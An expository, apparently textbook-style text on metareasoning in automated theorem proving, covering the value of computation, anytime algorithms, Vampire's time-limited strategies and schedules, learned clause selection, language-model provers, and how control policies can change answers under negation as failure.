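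E[U(α_c) − U(α)] − the cost of the delay.

U is the utility of an action, meaning how good its result is, and E is the average over the possible results of c. The program evaluates both actions using the information it would have after the computation. If the computation doesn't change which action the program chooses, the difference is zero.

Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two routes. Route A takes 30 minutes. Route B takes 20 minutes if a bridge is open and 50 if it is closed, and the robot considers these equally likely. Since B takes 35 minutes on average, the robot prefers A. It could work out from a timetable whether the bridge is open. Half the time, it would find that the bridge is open and save 10 minutes by switching to B. Otherwise it would keep to A and save nothing. The expected saving is therefore 5 minutes, minus the time spent reasoning. If the reasoning takes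 2 minutes, it saves 3 minutes on average. If it takes 6, it loses a minute on average, so the robot should take A immediately.

If B took 32 minutes even with the bridge open, the robot would choose A whatever the timetable showed, so consulting it would only cause delay. A student summary of the book by Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, lists these two cases in which computation is not worthwhile: the delay outweighs the gain, or the result can't change the decision.

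A program can use the theory only with some simplifying assumptions. One is that the program can predict with certainty what its actions lead to and is unsure only how good the results are. Another is that the loss from delay can be calculated separately and subtracted from the value of the action. This second assumption holds if each minute of thinking delays the delivery by a minute, but not if the bridge may close while the robot is thinking.

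A program also can't consider every possible sequence of computations, so it usually values each computation as if it would act immediately afterwards. This can make it stop computing too early. Suppose route B has two bridges, each open with probability one half. The route takes 10 minutes if both are open and 60 otherwise, and checking a bridge takes one minute. Learning that one bridge is open reduces B's average to 35 minutes, which is still longer than route A's 30, so a program that looks only one computation ahead checks neither bridge. But checking both would save 20 minutes in a quarter of cases, or 5 minutes on average, and take at most 2 minutes.

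The number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. Because choosing computations optimally is intractable, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, use learning to approximate the optimal choice. Their method uses the fact that the value of information is at least its value if the program acts immediately afterwards and at most the value of knowing everything, both of which are easier to calculate. For the two bridges, these bounds are 0 and 5 minutes, not counting the time for the checks.

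### Deliberating about deliberation

Calculating the value of a computation takes time too, so the program could also calculate whether that calculation is worthwhile, then whether this second calculation is worthwhile, and so on. If it had to justify every calculation this way, it would never act.

A builder can end this regress by fixing the control at some level, as Davis and Genesereth did. If the control rules are logical axioms, Smith suggests that the engine use them in the order the builder wrote them, without checking whether that order is best.

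A program can also deliberate in advance. Furcy (1999), in *Do the right thing*, another student summary of the book, reports that Russell and Wefald stress the importance of compilation, which turns conclusions a program would otherwise have to work out into knowledge it can use directly. The robot might learn once that the bridge is nearly always open in the morning and stop consulting the timetable before noon. Working this out still takes time, but that time is spread over many later decisions.

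Another approach treats the split between thinking about the problem and thinking about how to solve it as an optimisation problem. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, studied how to divide resources in this way. For a simple illustration, suppose a program has 100 seconds and spends x of them on control. Each remaining second then achieves 1 + x/20 times as much as it would without control. The total is

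(100 − x)(1 + x/20).

With no control, the program achieves 100 units of work. The best division is 40 seconds of control and 60 of problem solving, which achieves 60 × 3 = 180 units. At 80 seconds of control the total falls back to 100 units, and beyond that the program achieves less than it would with no control. A builder can find the best control time by testing different values beforehand, so the program doesn't have to calculate it for each problem.

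Bounded optimality generalises this idea. A program is boundedly optimal if it does best overall on a given machine, counting the time it spends on decisions. The builder can compare whole programs by their results, without any program having to work out whether its own deliberation is worthwhile. The result depends on the problems used for the comparison, so a different program may be best for other problems.

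### Programs that can stop at any time

An anytime algorithm has an answer ready whenever it is stopped, and usually finds a better one if given more time. Researchers studying planning under time pressure developed the idea in the 1980s. Such an algorithm makes Russell and Wefald's question easier to answer, because the program can compare the expected improvement with the delay as it runs.

Suppose a route planner finds a 60-minute route at once, a 45-minute route after 5 minutes, a 38-minute route after 10 and a 36-minute route after 15. Including planning time, the traveller arrives after 60, 50, 48 or 51 minutes. The planner should stop after 10 minutes, since the next 5 minutes of planning would shorten the journey by only 2 minutes. In practice, it has to estimate from earlier problems how much further planning would shorten the journey.

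A contract algorithm can use its time well only if it is given the deadline at the start. A programmer can make one interruptible by running it with a limit of 1 second, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, and keeping the latest answer. If somebody stops the program just before the 8-second run ends, nearly 15 seconds have passed and the program has the answer from the 4-second run. The last finished run always had more than a quarter of the elapsed time.

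A reasoning program can work like this if its answers are useful one at a time. An engine looking for all of Tillie's aunts can return those it has found so far, as long as it reports that the list may be incomplete. Proof search for a single statement is different, because an unfinished proof doesn't establish the statement. It is also very hard to estimate how much closer one more clause brings the prover to a proof. Provers therefore seldom calculate the value of each computation. Instead, they estimate roughly what they can finish before the deadline and divide their time among different attempts.

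### The Limited Resource Strategy

A prover using the given-clause algorithm may have a hundred times as many clauses waiting as it has processed. If it has to stop after a minute, it will never reach most of them. Riazanov and Voronkov (2001), in *Adaptive Saturation-Based Reasoning*, argue that a prover with a time limit can do much better with methods other than the ordinary complete ones. Their Limited Resource Strategy, developed for Vampire, discards the clauses the prover can't expect to reach.

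*First-Order Theorem Proving and VAMPIRE* (Kovács and Voronkov, 2013) describes how the theorem prover Vampire works within a time limit. Vampire measures how long it takes to process each given clause. This time usually grows during the search, because each new clause has more clauses to combine with. From time to time, Vampire estimates how its pace will change before the deadline, uses that estimate to set a limit on clause size, and discards any clause above the limit.

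Suppose the prover has used 20 of its 60 seconds and estimates that it can pick an average of 50 clauses a second in the time left, or about 2,000 more. If 50,000 clauses are waiting, the prover always picks the smallest, and the 2,000 smallest have at most 15 symbols, it can set the limit at 15 and discard all larger clauses. It may derive smaller clauses later, but it would pick those first and still not reach the larger ones.

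Discarding clauses saves both memory and time. It saves time because the Limited Resource Strategy builds on Otter's version of the algorithm, which uses waiting clauses to simplify others. For the same reason, discarding an unreachable clause can do harm, since the prover might have used it for a valuable simplification without ever picking it. The estimate of which clauses are unreachable may also be wrong, because the prover runs faster with fewer clauses and might have reached some of those it discarded.

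Even so, the strategy can find a proof faster when given a shorter time limit. Kovács and Voronkov write that if Vampire finds a proof in 10 seconds with no limit, it will usually also find one with a limit of 9 seconds. In some cases it succeeded with less than 5 per cent of the time it needed without a limit. They rated the strategy generally the best of Vampire's three versions of the given-clause algorithm, closely followed by the DISCOUNT version. In 2026, Chvalovský and colleagues were surprised that none of the five strategies chosen by an automatic search used DISCOUNT's version, although it was known to solve many problems that the others miss.

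Imposing a size limit makes the search incomplete, so if Vampire has imposed one at any point and then runs out of clauses, it can only report "unknown".

Vampire treats a shortage of memory in a similar way. When it approaches its limit, it discards some clauses and reuses the space. It may never recover them in the same run, because the given-clause algorithm doesn't repeat combinations it has already made. Prestwich's *Refutation by Randomised General Resolution* describes a randomised method that can avoid this problem. The program works on statements without "for every" and "there is". It uses a bounded amount of memory and will still eventually find a contradiction if there is one, but the time it needs is unpredictable and has no fixed limit.

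### Why several strategies beat one

For theorem provers, a strategy is one complete setting of the search options. Vampire has more than 200 options, which control everything from preprocessing to the ratio of clauses selected by size to those selected by age. *The Vampire Diary* (Bártek, Bhayat and colleagues, 2025) advises users against running a single strategy, since it probably won't suit the problem. Vampire's behaviour is so chaotic that even experts often guess wrong about which options will help.

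The usual remedy is a schedule, a list of strategies that each get a share of the time. Suppose a developer has 100 problems, a budget of 20 seconds for each, and two strategies:

- A solves 60 of the problems in 10 seconds and 62 in 20 seconds.
- B solves 45 in 10 seconds, including 15 that A doesn't solve in that time.

Running strategy A for the full 20 seconds solves 62 problems, only 2 more than it solves in the first 10. Using the second 10 seconds to run B instead adds 15 problems, for a total of 75, even though B is the weaker strategy. A strategy that is going to solve a problem often does so early, so it makes sense to switch to a different one after a while.

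The total is 75 in either order, but A should go first because it solves 60 problems in the first 10 seconds, while B would solve only 45. The same principle applies when ordering alternative rules, where the one with the highest chance of success per unit of work goes first.

Schedules became prominent in 1997, when the prover Gandalf unexpectedly won a division of CASC. *Regularization in Spider-Style Strategy Discovery and Schedule Construction* (Bártek, Chvalovský and Suda, 2024) attributes much of Gandalf's success to running several strategies one after another. Most strategies in a good schedule don't need to be complete or strong by themselves.

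A schedule also suits the Limited Resource Strategy, which works only with a time limit, because a schedule gives each strategy its own limit. These limits can be very short. In a log published by TPTP, one strategy in the 2025 version of Vampire reached its limit after 0.194 seconds, while still preparing to look for a counterexample.

### Building a schedule greedily

With hundreds of strategies and thousands of problems, a developer can't choose the shares by hand. The developer first runs every strategy on every problem and records how long each proof took. Choosing a time limit for each strategy so that the schedule solves as many problems as possible within the budget is then an NP-hard problem.

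A greedy method repeatedly adds whichever piece of running time solves the most new problems per second. It can start a new strategy or extend one that is already in the schedule, in which case it counts only the extra time. With the two strategies above, it makes these comparisons:

| Possible addition | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| A for 10 seconds | 60/10 = 6 | Already chosen |
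| A for 20 seconds in all | 62/20 = 3.1 | 2/10 = 0.2 |
| B for 10 seconds | 45/10 = 4.5 | 15/10 = 1.5 |

It chooses A for 10 seconds. A has then solved 30 of the 45 problems that B solves, so B adds only 15, but B is still a better choice than extending A.

The method can fail badly in contrived cases. Suppose strategy C solves 10 problems in 2 seconds, while D solves nothing for 19 seconds and then 80 problems in the 20th. C solves 5 problems per second and D solves 4, so the method chooses C first. If the budget is 20 seconds, only 18 remain, which is too few for D, and the schedule solves 10 problems instead of 80.

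The greedy method does much better on real data. Bártek, Chvalovský and Suda compared it with a commercial optimiser on 7,866 problems from TPTP, with a budget of about two minutes per problem. The optimiser took more than 16 hours to find the best schedule. The greedy method took less than a minute, and its schedule solved more than 99 per cent as many problems as the optimiser's. For shorter budgets, the optimiser had not finished after 24 hours.

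The greedy method also lets the developer build a schedule without fixing the budget in advance. The program can record each addition in order and replay the record until time runs out. These schedules are close to anytime algorithms, although their strategies run with fixed limits.

Bártek, Chvalovský and Suda followed the ideas of Spider, the tool Vampire's developers had long used to build schedules, to generate enough strategies to choose from. Their program picked an unsolved problem and tried random strategies on it. When a strategy succeeded, the program adjusted its options to make that proof as fast as possible, then ran the adjusted strategy on all the other problems. After 20 days on 120 processor cores, the program had 1,096 strategies, which together solved 6,796 problems.

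These experiments used Vampire 4.8, an older version, so the exact numbers are out of date, but the pattern of returns is still useful. With about two minutes per problem, Vampire's default strategy solved 4,264 problems. A schedule built from the first two hours of the search solved 5,403, one built from the first day solved 6,197, and one built from 20 days solved 6,449. The first day of search therefore produced about 88% of the total gain over the default strategy.

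Bhayat and Suda (2024), in *A Higher-Order Vampire*, used the same greedy method for a richer logic, in which statements can also be about properties and functions. At the shortest time limit, their schedule solved 2,067 problems and a good single strategy solved 1,811. Even at the third-shortest limit, the single strategy solved only 2,041. But Bhayat and Suda had developed the schedule on these same problems.

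### Overfitting

A schedule can do well on the problems its developers used but worse on new ones, which is called overfitting in machine learning. Strategies found as just described are especially prone to it because the program tunes each one to a single problem.

To measure the effect, Bártek, Chvalovský and Suda repeatedly split their problems at random, built a schedule on 80 per cent of them and tested it on the rest. They left out any strategy that the search had found using a test problem. With a budget of about 32 seconds, the greedy schedules solved 5,986 of the problems used to build them and 5,616 of the unseen ones, with both figures scaled to the full set of 7,866 problems.

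The difference arises partly because the method keeps adding short time slices in which a strategy solves only one or two particular problems. A schedule does better on unseen problems if it gives more time to strategies that solve many problems. One way to do this is to change the greedy score from n/t to n^α/t, where n is the number of additional problems solved, t is the extra time and α is greater than 1.

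Suppose one addition solves 2 problems in 5 seconds and another solves 1 problem in 2 seconds. The second has the higher ordinary score, 0.5 compared with 0.4. With α = 1.5, the first has the higher score because it rises to about 0.57 while the second stays at 0.5.

| Greedy score | Problems used to build the schedule | Unseen problems |
|---|---|---|
| n/t | 5,986 | 5,616 |
| n^1.7/t | 5,905 | 5,704 |

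Using the new score solves 81 fewer of the problems it was built on, but 88 more unseen ones. Another remedy is to give some credit for solving a problem with a second strategy, in case the first fails on a similar new problem. This also helped, but less.

Better optimisation of the schedules helped less on unseen problems. With a two-minute budget, the optimiser's schedules solved 45 more of the problems used to build them than the greedy schedules did, but only 8.5 more of the unseen ones.

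A schedule can overfit to the timings of earlier runs. Bártek, Chvalovský and Suda built one that was expected to solve 6,789 problems within CASC's time limit, but it solved 6,612 when they ran it in Vampire. Of the 178 expected proofs that didn't appear, 121 were due at the very end of a strategy's share of the time. The greedy method had ended those shares where the proofs had appeared in earlier runs, plus a small margin, so even a slightly slower run could miss them. They measured time by counting processor instructions, which vary less than seconds do, but still too much for such tight limits. They recommend running the chosen strategies again before setting the final limits.

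The same schedule covered all but seven of the 6,796 problems that at least one of their strategies could solve. They conclude that a competition must include many new problems each year to avoid testing mainly memorisation.

### Results from 2026

Chvalovský and colleagues ran a larger experiment in 2026, on 15,500 TPTP problems with about 12 seconds per strategy. They first searched for just five strategies, each chosen to solve as many as possible of the problems the earlier ones had missed:

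| Strategy | Problems solved alone | New problems added |
|---|---|---|
| First | 9,265 | 9,265 |
| Second | 8,395 | 826 |
| Third | 8,999 | 298 |
| Fourth | 5,936 | 243 |
| Fifth | 8,078 | 87 |

Vampire's default strategy solved 8,574 problems. The fourth strategy solved by far the fewest on its own but added nearly three times as many to the total as the fifth. The fourth was the only strategy to select premises with SInE, which probably explains why it solved problems that the others did not.

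Running all five strategies in full takes about a minute and solves 10,719 problems, or 69 per cent. Chvalovský and colleagues then spent 20 days collecting 569 strategies and built a greedy schedule from them. After 12 seconds, the schedule had solved 67.8 per cent of the problems, compared with 60 per cent for the best single strategy.

Adding strategies in which a neural network picks the clauses raised the figure at 12 seconds to 76.1 per cent. Without a tight time limit, those strategies increased the number of problems solved by only 4.1 per cent, because the ordinary strategies already covered most of what Vampire could prove.

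Chvalovský and colleagues built and tested these schedules on the same problems, so the percentages are probably too high for new problems. They also calculated the percentages from the recorded times of separate runs, the method that had overestimated the 2024 schedule's performance by nearly 3 per cent.

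## Learning the control policy from past proofs

A developer who builds a schedule learns from past runs which strategies solve which problems. Records of those runs also show which choices inside each search led to a proof. A program can use these records to learn control rules or to train a neural network that scores clauses. Either way, consulting what the program has learned takes time, and in early systems this sometimes took more time than it saved.

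### The utility problem

In the 1980s Steven Minton and his colleagues built PRODIGY, a planning program that learned control rules by explaining its own successes and failures. Suppose a planner tries to get a robot with a red box into room 5 and fails because the door is locked and the only key is inside. A proof that the attempt had to fail mentions the lock and the key but not the box, so the planner can learn the general rule never to try to enter a locked room whose only key is inside.

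Such a rule is correct, since it follows from what the planner already knows about doors and keys. But the planner now has to test the rule's conditions whenever it considers entering a room. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, require the total benefit of such knowledge to outweigh the total cost of testing whether it applies. The lecture notes *Explanation-Based Learning* give Minton's measure of a rule's utility, which is

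s × p − m.

Here s is the average time the rule saves when it applies, p is the probability that it applies when the planner tests it, and m is the average time a test takes. If a rule saves 50 milliseconds, applies in one test out of 20 and takes 4 milliseconds to test, its utility is 50 × 0.05 − 4 = −1.5. The planner loses an average of 1.5 milliseconds per test, although the rule is true and sometimes helps. Simplifying the conditions so that a test takes 1 millisecond would turn the loss into a gain of 1.5 milliseconds.

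PRODIGY simplified its rules for this reason, then monitored them in use and discarded those that took more time to apply than they saved. *Book Review* (Zito-Wolf, 1991), a review of Minton's book, reports that PRODIGY typically kept only about 20 per cent of the rules it generated. With those rules, it solved problems two to three times faster than without learning, and nearly as fast as with rules written by hand. The problems came from three small domains (stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms, and scheduling jobs in a workshop). Most of the useful rules came from failed choices or from goals that interfered with each other.

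Zito-Wolf points out that a rule which removes choices at every step should save more time as problems get larger, and that Minton's data don't clearly show this. He also doubts that the monitor always rated rules correctly, because it could have credited useless rules with some of the time that good rules had saved. *Approximating Learned Search Control Knowledge* describes a system called ULS that searches through whole sets of rules, guided by utility.

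Kim and Rosenbloom, in *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*, separate two causes of the problem. A program may learn so many rules that finding the relevant ones takes too long, or a single rule may take a great deal of work to match. They studied the second cause because improved matching methods had largely dealt with the first, as shown by one system that learned over a million rules while the work of matching grew more slowly than the number of rules.

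Their example is a program that finds its way across a grid of points. It starts at A, which is next to B and D, and has to reach C. Under an existing control rule, it tries the point on the right first, so it goes from A to B and then to C. The program then learns to replace this search with the rule that a goal is reachable if some point is next to both the start and the goal. The learned rule leaves out the preference for going right because it affected only the program's speed.

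To match the new rule, the program has to consider every two-step path from A, three through B and three through D, while the original search followed only one. If every point has three neighbours, matching a learned rule for a ten-step journey could mean considering 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths. Applying a learned rule can therefore take far longer than solving the problem again.

Kim and Rosenbloom changed the learning method so that the rule keeps the control advice and other information that made the original search efficient. They proved that using such a rule never takes more computation than the problem solving it replaces. The learned rules are somewhat narrower, and the guarantee holds only relative to the search that produced each rule, so a rule that rarely applies can still have negative utility.

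### ENIGMA and the move to learned scores

Instead of matching thousands of control rules, a theorem prover can learn a single function that scores every clause. Schulz worked on learning from earlier proofs in the 1990s, and *ENIGMA* (2017) revived the idea for the prover E. *MizAR 60 for Mizar 50* (2023) explains that ENIGMA takes positive and negative examples from earlier successful searches and trains a model to tell useful clauses from useless ones.

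The first version turned each clause into a list of numbers, such as how often certain combinations of symbols occur in it, and scored the clause by their weighted sum. This was fast enough for the millions of clauses that E generates. But the numbers depended on symbol names, so what the model learned about "parent" was useless in a file where the same relation was named "p17".

*Fast and Slow Enigmas and Parental Guidance* (2021) traces the later versions, which used decision trees, then neural networks, and eventually ignored symbol names. Some used graph neural networks, which represent a set of clauses as points joined by links, where each point collects information from its neighbours. These were slower, so the developers added a separate server for evaluating clauses, as *The Isabelle ENIGMA* (2022) describes.

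These systems produced large gains before 2025, mostly on collections whose problems have a common origin. In 2021, *Improving ENIGMA-Style Clause Selection While Learning From History* reported that a network whose only input was how Vampire had derived each clause improved results by 41 per cent on a selected set of verification problems. By 2023, ENIGMA and related methods could prove about 75 per cent of the "bushy" Mizar problems and 60 per cent of the "chainy" ones. Gains were harder to achieve on TPTP, whose problems come from many sources and are written in many ways.

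### How Vampire's network learns

*Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* describes the network that Vampire now uses for learned guidance. One part reads the original problem once, as a graph, and produces a list of numbers for each symbol and each original clause. During the search, a second part combines these numbers according to how each new clause was derived, and a third combines them according to the symbols the clause contains. A final part calculates a score from both results and 12 simple measurements of the clause, such as its age and size. Vampire always picks the waiting clause with the highest score.

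Training repeats a loop:

1. Vampire tries to solve the training problems. In the first round it uses its ordinary way of picking clauses.
2. It reruns each successful search and records which clauses were waiting at every pick, and which of these ended up in the proof.
3. The training program adjusts the network so that the proof clauses score higher than the others that were waiting with them.
4. Vampire tries the problems again with the adjusted network, which may solve new ones and so supply new proofs to learn from.

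To adjust the network, the training program turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of picking clause C is

e^(score of C) / (the sum of e^(score) over all waiting clauses).

Training increases the logarithm of this probability for clauses that belong to the proof. Suppose three clauses are waiting and only the first belongs to the proof. The rate at which the logarithm changes is 1 minus the clause's probability for its own score, and minus the other clause's probability for each of the other scores. One step of size 1 therefore has this effect:

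| Waiting clause | Score | Probability | Change in score | New score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof clause | 1.00 | 24% | +0.76 | 1.76 | 55% |
| First other clause | 2.00 | 67% | −0.67 | 1.33 | 36% |
| Second other clause | 0.00 | 9% | −0.09 | −0.09 | 9% |

The proof clause now has the highest score. The clause that had been ahead of it drops the most, while the one that already had a low score hardly changes. The real program changes scores indirectly, by adjusting the network's internal numbers, which also changes the scores of similar clauses in other problems.

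The program averages these adjustments so that a long search doesn't count for more than a short one. ENIGMA's training pooled all the clauses the prover had picked, whereas Vampire's training compares each proof clause with the other clauses waiting at the same moment. A clause can therefore count as a good choice when all the alternatives at that moment are worse.

Vampire scores each clause only once, however much the search changes afterwards. It also waits to score new clauses until it next has to pick one. By then it has often simplified or deleted many of them, and it can score the rest together, which is faster.

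The network still uses nearly 40 per cent of the instruction limit. Out of 30,000 million processor instructions, about 10 seconds, Vampire used on average 470 million to load the network, 1,740 million to read the problem and 9,420 million to score clauses. But on problems that both versions solved, the guided prover needed on average 5.5 times fewer picks than the default strategy, and it needed more picks in only 7.2 per cent of cases. On TPTP problems kept out of training, Vampire with the best network solved 20 per cent more than it did with the default strategy.

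In a longer experiment, with about 39 seconds per problem, the prover solved 130 problems that no system had solved when TPTP last rated their difficulty. Of these, 49 had no earlier recorded solution. The network had trained on the whole library, but it could not have copied these proofs from the default strategy it started from, because that strategy had solved none of these problems.

The network-guided version also lacks the usual protection for fairness, because it has a single queue sorted by score and never picks by age.

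### Four collections of problems

Chvalovský and colleagues (2026) tested whether this guidance works outside TPTP. They used three collections of problems from proof assistants, which are programs for writing computer-checked proofs. The Mizar problems are "bushy", meaning they include only the needed premises. The Isabelle and CoqHammer problems come from "hammers", tools that translate an unfinished goal in a proof assistant into first-order logic and send it to an automatic prover.

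They trained a separate network on each collection for 25 rounds and gave Vampire about 12 seconds per problem. In each pair of numbers below, the first is for the default strategy and the second for the same strategy with the network choosing clauses.

| Collection | Training problems solved | Gain | Test problems solved | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPTP | 8,511 → 10,864 of 15,500 | 27.6% | None kept aside | |
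| Mizar | 4,733 → 10,098 of 15,000 | 113.4% | 1,543 → 3,101 of 5,000 | 101.0% |
| Isabelle | 6,435 → 8,788 of 15,000 | 36.6% | 2,178 → 2,715 of 5,000 | 24.7% |
| CoqHammer | 2,813 → 9,799 of 30,000 | 248.3% | 399 → 772 of 5,000 | 93.5% |

The test results show that the networks learned something that applies to new problems from the same source. On Mizar, the guided prover solved twice as many test problems as the unguided one. The 27.6 per cent gain on TPTP is weaker evidence because it was measured on the training problems. Chvalovský and colleagues argue that a separate test is not strictly necessary, since a network must generalise to solve a problem for the first time. That is reasonable for the first solution, but later rounds train on that solution too. In the other three collections, the gain was always smaller on the test problems than on the training problems, so 27.6 per cent is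 probably too high for new TPTP problems.

The largest drop, from 248.3 to 93.5 per cent, was on CoqHammer. Chvalovský and colleagues suggest this may be because they separated training problems from test problems more strictly there. For Mizar and Isabelle they chose test problems at random, so a training problem could come from the same chapter as a test problem. For CoqHammer they took all the test problems from packages they had not used to train the network.

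More training did not always help with new problems. Test results for Mizar improved through all 25 rounds, but those for Isabelle hardly changed after the fifth round and were best at the tenth.

### Why the networks did not transfer

Chvalovský and colleagues then used each network on the collections it had not trained on. It generally solved fewer problems than the default strategy without a network, and the longer it had trained on its own collection, the worse it did on the others.

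The TPTP network improved Vampire's results on Mizar, but TPTP contains 1,840 problems taken from Mizar. A network trained on TPTP without them soon fell below the default strategy as well.

Chvalovský and colleagues suspect that the networks mainly learn to cope with how a collection's problems are encoded. Basic first-order logic has no types, so a translation into it must add a way to record that x is a number. The Mizar problems use conditions called guards, as in "if x is a number, then x + 0 = x". The Isabelle problems instead attach tags to the terms, somewhat like writing "number(x)" in place of x.

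In clause form, the guarded statement becomes "x is not a number, or x + 0 = x". A network might learn that a Mizar clause with many such leftover conditions is rarely worth picking. This rule would save time on Mizar, but it has little to do with mathematics and wouldn't help on Isabelle, where the clauses contain tags instead.

One of their examples shows how badly a network can rank unfamiliar clauses. The TPTP network solved one problem after about 160 picks, and no clause in the proof was ever further back than about fiftieth in the queue. They then calculated how the CoqHammer network would have ranked the same clauses. The last clause in the proof, which the TPTP network had put first, would have started at about position 8,000.

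This example doesn't show that the encoding was the cause, and Chvalovský and colleagues write that they have found no single dominant explanation by studying individual problems. The collections also differ in subject and in how many irrelevant premises they contain. A network trained on Mizar failed on a "chainy" Mizar problem that the TPTP network could solve, perhaps because its training problems were all "bushy". The Isabelle collection could be used to test the effect of encoding, since its makers supplied every problem in two encodings and the study used only one. If a network trained on one encoding did badly on the same kind of problem in the other, the encoding would be a likely cause.

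Training one network on all four collections took 17 days and recovered most of the loss. The joint network reached 100 per cent of the specialised network's performance on TPTP, 99.4 per cent on Mizar, 101.4 per cent on Isabelle and 95.3 per cent on CoqHammer. Evidently a network with about a quarter of a million adjustable numbers can handle all four. It may do so by detecting which collection a problem comes from and scoring the clauses accordingly. If so, it could still do badly on a fifth collection.

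### How much guidance adds to a schedule

The gains described so far are for a single strategy. Chvalovský and colleagues trained a network for each of the five complementary strategies they had found for TPTP, and the strategies solved 24 per cent more problems on average. The first strategy solved 11,264 problems with its network, up from 9,265. This is more than the 10,719 that all five solved together without networks, and it takes a fifth of the time.

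The five guided strategies together solved 12,207 problems, 13.9 per cent more than the unguided five. The gain is smaller than for single strategies because the unguided strategies picked clauses in different ways and so solved partly different problems, and guidance replaces those different ways of picking clauses with a network. A single network trained for all five did almost as well, with 12,195 problems.

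The networks added even less after the 20-day searches for more strategies. The ordinary strategies covered 12,720 problems and the guided ones 13,195. Together they covered 13,247, which is 4.1 per cent more than the ordinary ones alone. At about 10 seconds, the limit that matters to users of a hammer, the gain was 12.2 per cent.

Guidance can also make up for a less efficient set of inference rules. Vampire normally uses orderings to limit which clauses it combines. It solved 55.3 per cent of the TPTP problems with these orderings and 40.4 per cent without them. A trained network raised the version without orderings to 61.3 per cent, above the unguided default. The default with its own network reached 70.3 per cent, so the orderings still helped.

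### Language models that propose proof steps

A language model connected to a proof assistant can suggest steps that aren't on any existing list, whereas a network that scores clauses can only choose among statements the prover has already derived. The assistant shows the model the current goal and what is known so far, and the model writes a tactic, a command that proves the goal or reduces it to subgoals. The assistant then runs the tactic and returns either the remaining subgoals or an error.

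Some proofs need an idea that the question doesn't contain. Suppose the goal is to prove that the sum of the first n odd numbers is always a perfect square. Induction would prove the statement for n = 1 and then show that if it holds for n, it holds for n + 1. The second step fails because adding the next odd number to an unknown square need not give another square. The proof works if someone first proposes the stronger statement that the sum is exactly n², because the next odd number is 2n + 1 and n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². A language model can propose this statement because it can write any statement, including many that are false or useless.

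AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in November 2025, searches for a proof step by step. A single network suggests tactics and estimates how promising the remaining subgoals are, and a search program chooses which branch to extend. After people translated the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad into the language of the proof assistant Lean, the system proved three of them. Some proofs took up to three days.

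Other models write a complete proof, which the proof assistant then checks. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2, released in April 2025, partly on proofs that another model had split into subgoals for a smaller model to solve. DeepSeek reported that the model proved 82.4 per cent of a standard set of school competition problems with 32 attempts at each, and that increasing the number of attempts to 8,192 raised this to 88.9 per cent. On harder problems from a university competition, it proved 49 of 658.

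Vampire's network has about a quarter of a million adjustable numbers and scores thousands of clauses within seconds. DeepSeek's has 671 billion and takes far more computation to produce one suggestion, so each suggestion has to advance the proof much further. A bad score only delays a clause that Vampire still has, but if DeepSeek's model never suggests a necessary step, the proof assistant has nothing to search. As with LCF's search strategies, a bad choice by either network can't make the system prove anything false.

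The methods can work together when a language model proposes the main subgoals and leaves the small ones to a hammer. The prover behind the hammer then has a few seconds for each subgoal, and trained clause selection helps most under such short time limits.

### Adding a learned policy to a reasoning program

A builder should settle the encoding, the inference rules and the main options before training, because what the network learns depends on them. Chvalovský and colleagues warn that a network trained on searches that never use a certain inference rule will probably be a poor guide for a strategy that uses that rule a lot. Training also requires enough solved problems. The team used twice as many training problems for CoqHammer as for Mizar or Isabelle because the default strategy solved so few CoqHammer problems.

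The next step is to set aside test problems by origin. If 1,000 problems come from 20 projects, it's better to keep four whole projects for testing than to pick 200 problems at random, because related problems from one project often share definitions and even parts of proofs. The builder should also check for problems that appear in more than one collection, like the Mizar problems inside TPTP. If users will bring problems from new sources, at least one test collection should come from a source not used in training.

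The comparison must include the network's own running time as well as the number of picks, just as Minton's utility calculation includes the time spent using a rule. In the 10-second experiment with Vampire, loading the network and reading the problem took an average of about 0.77 seconds. Suppose the network also doubles the time per pick but reduces the number of picks by a factor of 5.5. A search that takes T seconds without guidance then takes 0.77 + (2/5.5)T seconds with it. A 10-second search drops to about 4.4 seconds, but a 0.2-second search rises to more than 0.8. The network saves time only on searches that would otherwise take more than about 1.2 seconds, so a program that receives mostly easy questions would be slower with it.

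An ordinary second strategy could use the same time and needs no training, so the builder should measure how many more problems the whole schedule solves with the network.

Finally, the builder should keep an unguided strategy in the schedule. With a 12-second limit, it could run for the first second and solve many easy problems before a network had finished loading, leaving the network 11 seconds for the rest. The unguided strategy may add little on familiar problems when there is plenty of time. In the 20-day experiment, only 52 of the 13,247 problems needed an ordinary strategy. On problems from a new source, it could easily do better than the network, so it should get a larger share of the time until tests on that source show that the network does better. The program should also record which strategy solves each problem. If the unguided one starts solving many problems that the network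 misses, the incoming problems have probably changed and the network needs new training.

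## Testing whether control changes the answers

A faster control policy is an improvement only if the program still gives the right answers. How the program reaches its conclusions determines whether changing the policy can change its answers.

Control can't make a sound engine's proofs invalid. With ordinary logic, a new policy may therefore change "yes" to "no proof found", or the reverse, but it should never change "yes" to "no". If two policies give opposite answers, either the engine has a bug or the knowledge base contradicts itself. Suppose the knowledge base says that Pat is a child, that Pat is an employee, and that no child is an employee. Under one policy, the engine may find the recorded fact that Pat is an employee, and under another it may prove that Pat isn't.

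Some programs go beyond ordinary logic by treating a missing proof as evidence, deleting facts, or weighing evidence for and against a conclusion. In these programs, control can change the answers even if the engine has no bugs and the data are consistent.

### Negation as failure under a limit

Negation as failure treats a statement as false because the program could not prove it. Suppose an accounting firm uses these rules to check whether two companies are independent:

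```
linked(x, y) ← owns(x, y)
linked(x, y) ← owns(x, z), linked(z, y)
independent(x, y) ← not linked(x, y)
```

Company A owns B, B owns C, C owns D, and D owns E. Proving that A is linked to E takes four applications of the rules for links. If the engine stops after three, it finds no proof and concludes that A and E are independent. With a limit of four, it finds the link and rejects that conclusion.

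A tighter limit usually reduces the number of conclusions, but here it adds a false one. Any other control decision that keeps the program from finding the proof has the same effect. For example, the program might leave out the fact that C owns D because it looked irrelevant.

Negation as failure is reasonable if the knowledge base lists every ownership fact and the engine has tried every possible proof. The engine therefore has to distinguish a search that tried every proof from one that stopped at its limit. If the search stopped at its limit without finding a link, the engine can't conclude "not linked", so "independent" is unknown, and so is anything that depends on it, unless the engine can prove it some other way.

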